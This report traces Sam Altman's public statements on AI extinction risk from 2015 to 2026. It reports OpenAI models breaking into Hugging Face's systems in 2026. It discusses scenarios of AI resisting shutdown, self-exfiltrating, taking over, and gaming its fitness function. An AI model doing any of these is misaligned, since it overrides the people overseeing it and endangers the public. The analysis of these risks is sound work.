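# Sam Altman's public statements on the risk of human extinction from AI

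## What did Altman say about AI and extinction in 2015, and why?

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Since 2015 he has publicly discussed the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill every human being, and for most of that time he has also worked to build such AI. His statements range from careful written arguments to one-line remarks on stage.

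In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that invests small sums in very young companies. He had held the job since 2014, according to the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. He was an investor who wrote a blog. He had spent time in Stanford's AI lab as a student but was not an AI researcher.

*Extinction* means the death of all humans. *Existential catastrophe* includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but never regain control over what happens to them. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals and values that its makers and users intend. *p(doom)* is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. It is hard to interpret because people disagree about what counts as comparable.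 In 2015, Altman used the term *superhuman machine intelligence*, or SMI, for AI that surpasses humans. Most people now say *superintelligence*.

### "Machine intelligence, part 1"

In 2015, Altman was arguing against people who found the whole subject silly. His blog post *Technology predictions* lists confident forecasts that failed, with quotations from Lord Kelvin on X-rays and Ernest Rutherford on atomic power. The last entry is the view that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) is "prima facie ridiculous", which Altman credited to "many otherwise smart people, 2015".

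Altman discussed the risk of extinction at length in a two-part post in early 2015. *Machine intelligence, part 1* opens by calling the creation of SMI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a sentence that a senator quoted to him at a hearing in 2023. His comparison with disease shows that he meant extinction literally. He thought an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate was "more certain to happen", but unlikely to kill every last person, as SMI could. He did not explain why. The natural reading is that an intelligence with a reason to remove people might search for survivors, which a virus does not do.

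In the scenario Altman considered more probable, the SMI kills people out of indifference rather than malice. It "simply doesn't care about us much either way", but it has some other goal, and most goals could make use of resources that humans now use. When it takes those resources, people die as a side effect. Altman compared this to washing our hands, which we do because we don't want bacteria to get in the way of our plans, not because we wish them ill. He also thought a world without humans would be a clear advantage for certain goals, such as self-preservation.

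He thought such goals could come from the way programmers build these systems. Most systems have a "fitness function", a score that the program tries to raise. He wrote that someone will probably try "survive and reproduce" as the score eventually, and that even if nobody does, surviving helps a program raise many other scores. He had also learned at Stanford that programs "often achieve their fitness function in unpredicted ways". This can be a small example of an alignment failure, in which the program does what the score rewards instead of what its programmer wanted.

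Altman expected AI progress to surprise people, partly because human-written software and computing power were both improving exponentially, and software that improves itself would add further exponential growth. Development might therefore look slow "and then all of a sudden go vertical", though he allowed that it might also be so gradual that people barely notice. He complained that people redefine intelligence each time a machine gets good at something, and gave chess, *Jeopardy* and self-driving cars as examples. He also argued that nobody understands how human intelligence works, and that it might come down to a few algorithms running on a great deal of computing power, since chimp brains look much like ours but do far less. "We could be completely off track, or we could be one algorithm away," he said. He declined to say whether the timeline was ten years or a hundred.

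The only book Altman credited was *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which he called the best thing he had seen on the topic. He did not say which ideas he took from it, so its influence has to be inferred, but their views overlap heavily. Bostrom argued that an AI with almost any final goal would find survival and resources useful, and Altman's indifference scenario relies on the same idea. Bostrom also took seriously the possibility of a very fast jump to superhuman ability.

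### A ranking and a probability

"Greatest threat" is a ranking. It places SMI above the other things that might end humanity and leaves open how likely any of them is. The chance that a given danger causes extinction is the product of two numbers:

P(extinction from X) = P(X happens) × P(everyone dies, if X happens)

Altman's statement that superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) is probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence ranks SMI above other threats without giving the odds of extinction. The word "probably" expresses his confidence in that ranking, not the chance that everyone dies. He gave no figures, but made-up ones can illustrate the difference. Suppose an engineered pandemic has a 50% chance of happening and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. The extinction risk from it is then 0.05%. If SMI has an 80% chance of arriving and a 1% chance of killing everyone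 if it arrives, its extinction risk is 0.8%, which is sixteen times as high but still leaves humanity almost certain to survive. If that 1% were 60%, the risk would be 48%. Altman's statement would be true in both cases.

The posts come closest to a forecast in a few other lines. Altman wrote that surviving SMI "may not be possible." One of his four favorite explanations for the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens, was that biological life always ends up building machines that wipe it out. In part 2 he wrote that the good outcome, in which SMI solves many of humanity's serious problems, "is not the default case". A reader can fairly conclude that Altman expected a bad outcome if nobody intervened, but a bad outcome could fall well short of extinction.

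The weakest step in Altman's argument is the one from a badly chosen goal to human extinction, not the claim that SMI will arrive at some point. He supports that step only with a student's experience with small programs and an analogy to handwashing. The analogy shows that indifference is enough to cause harm, but not extinction, since people have washed their hands for a very long time without wiping out bacteria. To cause extinction, the AI would also need either a goal with no natural stopping point or a reason to see people as a danger to its plans. Altman hinted at the second possibility in his remark on self-preservation but did not develop it.

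Altman's claim about speed matters because gradual progress would let people see small failures and correct them, while a sudden jump might not give them a second chance. But much of his argument that AI could surprise us rests on how little we know, which is as consistent with a wait of a hundred years as with one of ten, as he more or less admitted. The post does establish that AI could be lethal without being evil, and that uncertainty about timing is a poor reason to wait.

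A columnist in Fortune (2015) objected that the past "suggests that humans eventually harness technology, not the other way around", and claimed not to be frightened. Altman partly answered this objection in another post from that period, "The Software Revolution". He argued that the atomic bomb is a misleading precedent because enriching uranium happens to take the resources of a nation, while an AI that could end human life might need only "a few hundred people in an office building" with laptops. His argument weakens the reassurance that people draw from the nuclear case, but it doesn't show that they will fail to harness AI. To show that, Altman still needs the claim that SMI will act on its own goals.

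### "Machine intelligence, part 2"

In the second post Altman asked the US government, and all others, to regulate the development of SMI. He generally thought that governments over-regulate technology, but made an exception "when the survival of humanity is in question". He wanted the rules to cover misuse, such as an attack on financial markets or air traffic control, as well as what he called the "accident" case, in which an SMI acts unpredictably. Washington would need a new agency for this, since in his view it had lost the trust of the tech community. He made five proposals:

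1. Observe progress. Regulators should look for groups anywhere in the world that are training a significant machine intelligence or getting help from one. Companies should periodically show regulators what their systems can do, without having to disclose how.
2. Require safeguards during development. Past a certain point, for instance, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, get human approval for each round of self-improvement, and submit parts of the code to outside review.
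3. Give the first SMI operating rules. It must cause humanity no direct or indirect harm; it must detect other SMIs under development but do nothing about them; and beyond that it must have no effect on the world.
4. Fund research and development generously at groups that comply, above all those doing safety research.
5. Work out a longer-term framework for living alongside SMI. The most optimistic version he could see was some kind of merger between humans and machines.

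Altman doubted that the safeguards would stop anything except accidental errors, because humans "will always be the weak link", and he wrote that nobody yet knew how to implement the operating rules. Those rules would let the first SMI only warn people about a second one, so the outcome would then depend on whoever built the second. His third proposal thus forbids what he had hoped for in "The Software Revolution", a good AI "that stops the bad one".

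He also thought there was time, since SMI was "probably still decades away". He thanked the people who had read drafts, singling out Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

### The Airbnb remark

Altman made his most famous remark of the year in early June 2015, when Mike Curtis, a vice president of engineering at Airbnb, interviewed him on stage at the company's Open Air conference. Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported the interview for Business Insider as a series of selected quotations. Discussing the growing market for AI, Altman said that it "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and added, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies."

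There are good reasons not to read the first half of the sentence literally, as a probability above 50%. That would be a far stronger claim than any in the blog posts. The sentence is structured as a joke, with the end of the world as the setup and a venture investor's consolation as the punchline, and it appears in the article among quips about a "mega-bubble" and cofounders who fight during their Y Combinator interviews. "The end of the world" is also undefined. In the same conversation, Altman said people would rather live beside a coal plant than a nuclear one because they are more sensitive to "theatrical extreme risk" than to the slow and boring kind.

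Despite the joke, Altman's worry seems to have been real. He also said that if he were Barack Obama he would commit "maybe $100 billion" to research and development on AI safety, and that he had recently invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*, interpreted the exchange as concern about alignment and noted that the sum was four orders of magnitude larger than the grant program of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published his note. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the field's main institutes at about $1 million each. The $100 billion was hypothetical and committed Altman to nothing, but it would be an odd figure to choose for a danger he considered only a joke.

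Afifi-Sabet (2026) was still presenting Altman's joke to readers in June 2026, in *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*.

### From the posts to OpenAI

By the time of the Airbnb interview, Altman had a second plan besides regulation. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include an email he sent Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, saying he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." In that case, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". This reasoning assumes that who builds AI first changes the odds of extinction, and that another competitor would not make the race faster and more careless. Altman does not defend either assumption in the email.

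Altman included safety in the plan from the start, writing in June that it "should be a first-class requirement". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* reports that in October he proposed a Safety Board, with Musk and himself as its first members, to act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he wanted bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity".

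The public wording was milder. *Introducing YC AI*, an early draft of the launch announcement from YC Research, described the problems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or outperforms people at most economically valuable work, as "ranging from job displacement to existential risk". The announcement that OpenAI (2015) published on 11 December, over the names of Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, omits that phrase. Its stated goal is to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without any need for profit, and it concedes that human-level AI could do unimaginable damage "if built or used incorrectly". That wording covers both alignment ("built") and misuse ("used") but doesn't mention extinction. The intended audience may explain the change, since Musk had told Altman three days earlier that the whole point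 of the release was to attract top talent.

OpenAI's 2015 launch announcement originally expressed the hope that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced that wording the same day, and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted it a day later. OpenAI's page now reads "as possible", without "safely".

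The founders' main answer to the danger was to distribute AI broadly. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that December that AI should be available to everyone, and not be "a single entity that is a million times more powerful than any human". He thought many AIs would keep the occasional bad actor in check. The blogger Scott Alexander quoted the interview in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* and objected that the founders were discussing who would "use" a superhuman intelligence "as if it were a microwave or something". He argued that if controlling such a system is the hard part, publishing the research gives it to the least careful team in the world, which will skip the testing and finish first. The objection is sound, and it applies most strongly to Altman, whose own post had described an AI that nobody was using. In January 2016 the founders received an email making the same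 complaint, and Sutskever replied that as they got closer to building AI "it will make sense to start being less open".

Altman's sincerity later became an issue in court. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that Altman "feigned altruism" and pretended to share Musk's fears in order to get his money and the use of his name. The journalist Karen Hao made a similar but milder argument on Democracy Now!, saying that Altman could not outspend Google or start before it, so he found a mission that would attract talent and public goodwill. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman denied the charge of betrayal when he testified in May 2026, and said that only a for-profit structure could raise the money that safe and powerful AI requires. The 2015 emails cannot show whether Altman was sincere, because he was writing to a man who already shared the fear and whose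 backing he wanted. The blog posts are better evidence, because he published them for anyone to read, months before there was a lab to recruit for, and in them asked governments to restrain the technology he would soon set out to build.

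## What did he mean by "lights out" and by signing the extinction statement in 2023?

OpenAI drew worldwide attention after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 12 January 2023, Connie Loizos, editor of the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC, interviewed Altman on stage at the newsletter's event in San Francisco. An audience member asked Altman for his best-case and worst-case scenarios for AI.

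Altman said the best case was so good that a person describing it sounds crazy. He imagined AI discovering more in one year than humanity has in seventy thousand years, and probes exploring the whole universe. He also described the bad case, because he thought it was important to say, as "like lights out for all of us."

He immediately added that he was "more worried about an accidental misuse case in the short term". He began to describe someone getting hold of a very powerful system, then broke off to say that "it's not like the AI wakes up and decides to be evil." He thought "traditional AI safety thinkers" reveal more about themselves than they mean to when they describe what AGI will be like. But he could see the accidental misuse case clearly and thought it "super bad", so he wanted much more safety and alignment work.

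Altman said "lights out for all of us" when asked about the worst that could ever happen. His nearer-term worry was accidental misuse. He gave no odds for either, and he didn't say what would cause "lights out." The phrase most naturally means that everyone dies, but it could also mean a collapse that leaves survivors.

"Accidental misuse" is a confusing phrase because misuse, unlike an accident, normally involves someone who means harm. If thieves stole a model and ran it carelessly, it might then pursue a goal nobody gave it. OpenAI might call that misuse, but the misaligned goal would make it a catastrophe for everyone else. Altman's unfinished sentence could describe this case or a much more ordinary one.

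Altman's remark about safety thinkers was unfair to them and to his own earlier writing. Bostrom argued that an AI could be dangerous merely by being indifferent to people, and Altman argued the same in 2015. Someone can reject the idea of an AI that "decides to be evil" and still fear an indifferent one.

He had changed his mind about alignment research, though. He told the audience that it and capabilities research were "almost the same thing", and that deep learning, the technique behind ChatGPT, was "just gonna solve all of these problems". This helps explain how he could talk about "lights out" and keep building AI. There is some truth in his view, since a more capable model is better at understanding what people want. But the risk of extinction comes from AI strong enough to kill everyone, and building it sooner doesn't show that it will be safe.

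### What the headlines dropped

Most people saw the remark in a headline. Bove's (2023) Fortune article, *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both…*, put "lights-out for all of us" in its headline and left out the sentences on misuse. Bove also wrote that Altman considered the technology's future "a toss-up", which sounds like even odds, but nothing in Altman's answer supports that. Jackson's Business Insider article, *The CEO of the company behind AI chatbot ChatGPT says the worst-case scenario…*, kept the line about misuse but cut the one about an AI that wakes up evil, and credited the question to Loizos. PC Gamer's *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out for all'* merged the two claims into one that Altman hadn't made. By June, Shin (2023) was listing the quotation in Fortune under the heading "Goodbye humanity".

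Altman raised the fear himself and said it was important. The headlines left out his view that the nearer danger came from people, and his impatience with the usual account of the more distant danger.

### "Planning for AGI and beyond"

Six weeks later, Altman set out his position in an OpenAI post, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He noted that some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious. OpenAI would be delighted if they were right, he wrote, but "we are going to operate as if these risks are existential." A company can do this even if it thinks the danger is unlikely. The word "extinction" does not appear in the post. Altman named two ways that superintelligence could do "grievous harm to the world": it could be misaligned, or an autocratic regime could get it well ahead of everyone else.

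His main remedy was to release AI gradually. If OpenAI released a series of systems, each somewhat stronger than the last, people could find problems while the stakes were low, and society would face fewer situations with only "one shot to get it right". He also wanted independent audits before release, and thought the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. He thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures". He did not think it possible or desirable to stop AGI forever, because the upside was so great.

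Altman had shared a draft with Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on aligning superhuman AI. Soares later published his comments beside the final wording. He greeted the sentence about existential risks with "hooray", but he doubted that OpenAI would live up to it, and he disagreed with most of the plan:

- Releasing weak systems one after another would not remove the one-shot problem. He expected a sharp change later on, whatever OpenAI had released before it, and the plan struck him as a rationalization for continuing the enjoyable work of making AI more capable.
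- Accidents were a far greater risk than misuse.
- Giving everyone access to early AGI was like putting "a nuclear bomb in every household".
- Capabilities were running far ahead of alignment. If work on capabilities stopped that day, alignment researchers would have many years of catching up to do, and if it went on at the current ratio, "we die".

In his published text, Altman partly agrees with Soares on the last point, calling for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. Overall, Soares had the impression that Altman had softened some sentences to make room for other views without engaging with the arguments. He added that OpenAI looked to be on track to get everyone killed.

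Whether gradual release is a good way to learn depends mainly on whether weak systems fail in ways that resemble the failures of strong ones. If a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to get away with behaving badly, years of experience with its predecessors could be falsely reassuring. Altman's own post partly supports Soares on this point. Altman expected the last part of the transition to be quick, even if it began gradually, and people would have the least time then to learn from one release before the next. Slowing down at critical junctures might fix that, but he didn't say how anyone would recognize a critical juncture or who would have to stop.

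In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change that promised to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. The comparison is a little harsh, since OpenAI was already testing its models before release, but OpenAI's post left all of its most demanding promises for later.

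### The Senate hearing

On 16 May 2023 Altman testified before a U.S. Senate Judiciary subcommittee alongside Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor and frequent critic of the AI industry. The official transcript, *Senate Hearing 118-037*, includes the exchange about his worst fear.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was chairing, read Altman his 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs," called that effect his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

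The 2015 post was plainly about people dying, but Altman did not correct him and talked about jobs. He expected a significant impact that was hard to predict, and "far greater jobs on the other side". He said GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, was "a tool, not a creature", and was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. Marcus, answering the same question, then said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that "he never told us what his worst fear actually is." Marcus thought it was relevant to find out.

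When Blumenthal gave him another chance, Altman replied that his worst fears were that the field, the technology and the industry "cause significant harm to the world". He said this could happen in many ways and was why he and his colleagues had started the company. "I think if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong," he said. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, wrote that Altman "mostly avoided specifics", which is fair. Altman had been more frank with an audience of venture capitalists four months earlier.

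His answers on policy are more revealing. Senator John Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology "to kill all of us", and asked what rules they would make. Altman proposed independent audits, a set of safety tests, and an agency that could grant and revoke licenses for the most capable systems. His example of a test was whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", that is, copy itself and escape from the company's computers. That test is about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, rather than about jobs. When Senator Jon Ossoff asked which capabilities should trigger licensing, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behavior and the ability to help create new biological agents. From these answers, he seems to have been worried about both misuse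 and loss of control but preferred not to say "extinction" to a senator.

### The extinction statement

Two weeks later he signed a statement that used the word "extinction". The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. Its full text is one sentence of 22 words, which calls for making the reduction of "the risk of extinction from AI" a priority for the whole world, alongside other dangers to entire societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

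The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Several of Altman's colleagues, including Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, also signed. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. No leaders from Meta had signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

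Signing the statement commits a person to the view that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk should be among the world's priorities. "Extinction" is narrower than "existential" and much clearer than "lights out", and it can't be read as a remark about jobs.

Four things are missing:

1. A probability. The priority of a danger depends on how bad it is and how much anyone can do about it, as well as on how likely it is. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War. Someone who believes in 1% can sign as honestly as someone who believes in 50%.
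2. A cause. Terrorists who use AI to design a plague and a misaligned superintelligence would both count as extinction from AI.
3. A date.
4. A policy. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, contrasted the statement with an open letter from that March, which Elon Musk had signed and which called for a six-month moratorium on developing the next generation of systems. People on both sides of that argument could sign the new sentence.

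The gaps were deliberate, as the drafters had trimmed the text to make it "as broadly acceptable as possible", according to a report carried by TechYes. The center said it wanted to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. But its press release had the headline "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which goes further than the statement, because the signatories had compared the priority the risks should get, not their size.

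By signing, Altman showed he was willing to endorse the word "extinction" in public. His Senate testimony is the better source for what he thought might cause it and what governments should do. Three weeks after signing, he told a Bloomberg conference that AI could go wrong in many ways but that the benefits outweighed the downsides, as Government Technology's *Sam Altman Calls AI 'Most Important Step Yet' for Humans, Tech* reported. One benefit he had in mind was an end to poverty, but he said "we're going to have to manage the risk to get there."

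### Was it marketing?

Criticism of the statement began about a day after its release. Salon's *Is AI really a threat on par with nuclear war?* (2023) noted that some of the signatories, including Altman, were pursuing profits from the products they warned about. Critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype* pointed to harm AI was already doing through biased algorithms, exploited labor and heavy use of resources. The linguist Emily Bender told Vice it was "no wonder" that corporations profiting from "data theft and labor exploitation" would want to "reframe the discussion".

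Critics often combine three accusations: that talk of extinction advertises how powerful the product is, invites regulation that favors the leading companies, and distracts from present harms. The evidence is different for each.

The usual reply to the charge that Altman's warnings are advertising is that he said the same thing in 2015, before he had an AI product to sell. This is a strong reply to the claim that he invented the fear to promote ChatGPT. It is weaker against the suspicion that he kept repeating a sincere belief because it had become useful, and even in 2015 the fear soon helped him recruit researchers. His conduct at the hearing is better evidence that the warnings weren't advertising. When Blumenthal quoted the most alarming sentence Altman had ever written, on the record and in front of the press, Altman talked about employment. If he had been using fear as advertising,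 he would have talked about extinction, though he could also have avoided the subject because he was afraid that Congress might stop him altogether.

Defenders also argue that if talk of extinction sold AI, the largest technology companies should have been the keenest on it, but most of their leaders played it down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft is the strongest example, because his company had put $13 billion into OpenAI and would have gained from any hype that worked. He told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast." In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2018 Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

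This refutes the idea that Big Tech as a whole manufactured the scare. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI didn't, because OpenAI was a young company that, unlike Apple, had a reason to persuade investors and recruits that its work was momentous. As a long-term sales pitch, the scare seems to have worked badly. In Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause*, a columnist wrote that the founders "seem baffled when people take them at their word".

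The charge about regulation has more merit. In Altman's favor, he had asked governments to restrain AI before he had a company to protect, and he told the Senate that licensing should not burden startups, individual researchers or open-source projects. His statement that he had "no equity in OpenAI" is weaker evidence, since a person can want power or a place in history as much as money. Licensing also has fixed costs, which a company with Microsoft's backing can bear more easily than a new rival trying to reach the frontier. And he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was "not for what these models are capable of today", so he was asking for strict rules on systems that OpenAI had not yet built, with little change for its current products. That makes sense if the worst danger lies in the future, but it would also suit a company that wanted to look responsible at little immediate cost.

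The complaint about distraction doesn't depend on Altman's motives, since even an honest warning can crowd out other subjects. That didn't happen at the hearing, where the senators spent most of their time on elections, copyright, local news, privacy and children, and extinction came up only briefly.

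## How did his framing change between 2024 and 2026?

Altman seldom used the word "extinction" in public after he signed the 2023 statement. In 2024 he mostly described dangers that people would survive, such as society going wrong in subtle ways or AI that only the rich can afford. By late 2026 his language was graver, but he was describing people permanently losing control of the future, which is an existential catastrophe whether or not anyone dies.

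### 2024: subtle harm and scarce chips

In February 2024 Altman spoke by video to the World Governments Summit in Dubai. According to Fortune (2024), he said that killer robots did not keep him up at night and that he worried more about "very subtle societal misalignments" that do their damage "through no particular ill intention". He said society could go "horribly wrong" but did not specify how. He had also argued in 2015 that harm doesn't require malice, but at that time he was describing an indifferent machine that kills everyone.

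In September 2024, Altman published an essay called "The Intelligence Age". According to Heise's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he warned that if computing power stays scarce, wars could break out over AI, and AI could become a tool for rich people. Both are dangers of having too little AI, and the remedy for both is more chips and energy, which OpenAI also needed for its business. Maginative's *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age* quotes him acknowledging "very complex and extremely high-stakes challenges", but he did not name extinction among them.

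In December, at the New York Times' DealBook Summit, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin asked Altman whether he trusted the government or anyone else to work out how to avoid the worst. Altman said he trusted researchers to do it, and that deep learning itself would help them. Morrow's CNN analysis, *Sam Altman, AI's biggest star*, summarized his answer as "the nerds are on it."

He had told a San Francisco audience much the same thing in January 2023. But an AI has to be trustworthy before anyone can rely on its help with making AI trustworthy. People might get around this by using weaker systems they already understand to check stronger ones, but that approach is still being researched and may not work. By June 2026 Altman was describing AI's help as necessary. In a note published by OpenAI, he and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that to make sufficient progress on alignment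 "we will need AIs to iterate alongside us." If they are right, human researchers can't solve the problem in time by themselves, which is less reassuring than what he told Sorkin.

### Did he soften steadily?

People often say Altman moved from fear in 2015 to reassurance in 2025, as OpenAI grew. Three of his statements from spring 2025 fit that account fairly well.

On 11 April, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, interviewed Altman on stage (transcribed by The Singju Post). Altman named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and models that improve themselves until people lose control of them as risks. He did not describe any of these in terms of extinction. He repeated his view that companies learn to make AI safe by releasing it while the stakes are low.

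On 8 May Altman testified to the Senate Commerce Committee at a hearing about staying ahead of China. He talked mainly about chips, electricity and the benefits of AI. When Senator Ted Cruz asked about a European-style system in which companies need government approval in advance, Altman agreed that it would be disastrous. Two years earlier he had asked a different Senate panel for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses.

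In June, Altman published an essay, *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", and that so far it was less weird than one might expect. The dangers he named were the loss of whole classes of jobs, superintelligence concentrated in too few hands, and "a small misalignment multiplied by hundreds of millions of people", but he did not mention extinction. His example of misaligned AI was a social media feed that keeps people scrolling against their own long-term wishes.

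In the essay, Altman also reverses one of his old arguments. In 2015 he feared that progress would look slow and then suddenly "go vertical", too fast for anyone to react. In 2025 he wrote that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", and is really one smooth curve. This is true of exponential curves, but it doesn't answer his earlier worry. People can still run out of time to fix a problem if each step comes sooner than the last, and in the same essay Altman imagined AI doing a decade's worth of research in a month.

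In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thanked Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine "when very clearly the default is for everything to be not fine". Altman had said much the same in 2015. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, from the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease, was friendlier but still warned that Altman was "hardly a disinterested observer" and meant to persuade as well as inform.

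Altman's plan in the essay does put alignment first. The world would solve it and only then "focus on making superintelligence cheap, widely available", and not too concentrated. He wrote that this "might be" the best path, which is mild wording given that the rest of the plan depends on solving alignment.

The story of steady softening breaks down six weeks later. On 22 July 2025, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank capital, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, interviewed Altman before an audience of bankers and regulators. He described three scenarios that frightened him:

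1. A hostile group or country gets superintelligence first and uses it before anyone else has a system strong enough to defend against it. It might design a biological weapon, bring down the power grid or break into the financial system. Altman complained that the world was not taking his company's warnings about biology and hacking seriously.
2. People lose control of an AI that does not want them to turn it off. He was less worried about this than about the first scenario, but thought it would be very grave if it happened.
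3. AI takes over by accident, without ever resisting anyone. People come to rely on its advice until a president can do no better than follow recommendations that no human fully understands.

He did not say that any of these would kill everyone. The first could, if the weapon were a deadly enough disease, and so could the second. The third would leave people alive but no longer in charge. The list, which he gave in the same summer as his gentlest essay, is franker and more specific than anything he told the Senate in 2023.

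Altman continued to focus on the third scenario. In October 2025 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). He said that if much of the world talks to one model, the model might shift what everyone believes without anyone planning it. He had described much the same fear in Dubai.

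His policy position did soften steadily up to the summer of 2025. He went from asking for licenses to opposing approval in advance, even as the models became more capable. OpenAI then moved part of the way back. In a statement on AI progress that November, it called the risks of superintelligent systems potentially catastrophic and raised the question of whether the whole field should slow down at some point to study them.

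### The Hugging Face incident and the September alarm

In July 2026 Altman publicly supported pacing AI development. That month OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Altman called the incident a wake-up call. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later said the company had told a quarter of the engineers on its production systems to temporarily stop building features and work on safety, according to InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім ШІ* (2026).

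His mood was sometimes lighter. In late July, Fortune (2026) quoted him on what might come after superintelligence. He said it was the first time in more than a decade that he had "thought about what is the next thing". On 2 September he spoke to technology ministers from the G20 countries in North Carolina. In an interview beforehand for Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said, "I don't want to go too doomer here," and "It has all gone quite well so far." He added that the challenge would get harder as models became more capable, but that the tools for meeting it were better too. On stage he called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists", who wanted to avoid both blind optimism and doomerism.

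About a week later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned on X that AI could destroy all of humanity and that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives." *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) compared the public reaction with that of February 2020, when people finally took seriously what scientists had been saying about COVID.

Altman told Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, in an interview on 11 September that no gamble with humanity is OK, and that he was willing to defy his investors if he had to pause work on AI or end it. He called OpenAI's planned stock market listing "ill-timed" given the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. He also alluded to a pact with other companies to slow down while safety work caught up. He thought more capability had to wait for progress on alignment and on monitoring models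 closely enough to catch them misbehaving.

The interview was much closer to Coxon's warning than to what Altman had said nine days earlier. It was about the risk to humanity as a whole, and Shontell also asked him about the odds.

### Two dangers

*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Altman wrote on X on 14 September that AI progress "could go very badly" in two ways. The first is that humans lose control of AI. He called this unacceptable, declared OpenAI "unapologetically on Team Humanity", and said that safety and alignment techniques must stay ahead of capabilities. The second is that one person, company or country uses an extraordinarily powerful AI to impose its worldview on everyone else, which "could be extremely dystopian". He said avoiding both requires a "narrow middle path".

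Reducing one of these dangers can increase the other. The surest way to keep dangerous AI under control might be to let only a few closely watched organizations build it, but those organizations would then hold the power Altman fears. Giving everyone strong AI would spread that power, but it would also increase the number of people who might lose control of a system or use it to kill. Scott Alexander raised this second risk in a 2015 criticism of OpenAI's founders. Altman at least acknowledges the tension in his post, which the founders did not do in their early enthusiasm for wide distribution.

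The list doesn't include extinction, though it could follow from the first danger, an AI that people can't correct. Such an AI might kill people, as in Altman's 2015 scenario, or keep them comfortable while ignoring what they want, and his phrase covers both outcomes. The second danger is an existential catastrophe only if it lasts, and a dictatorship with loyal machines might last a very long time.

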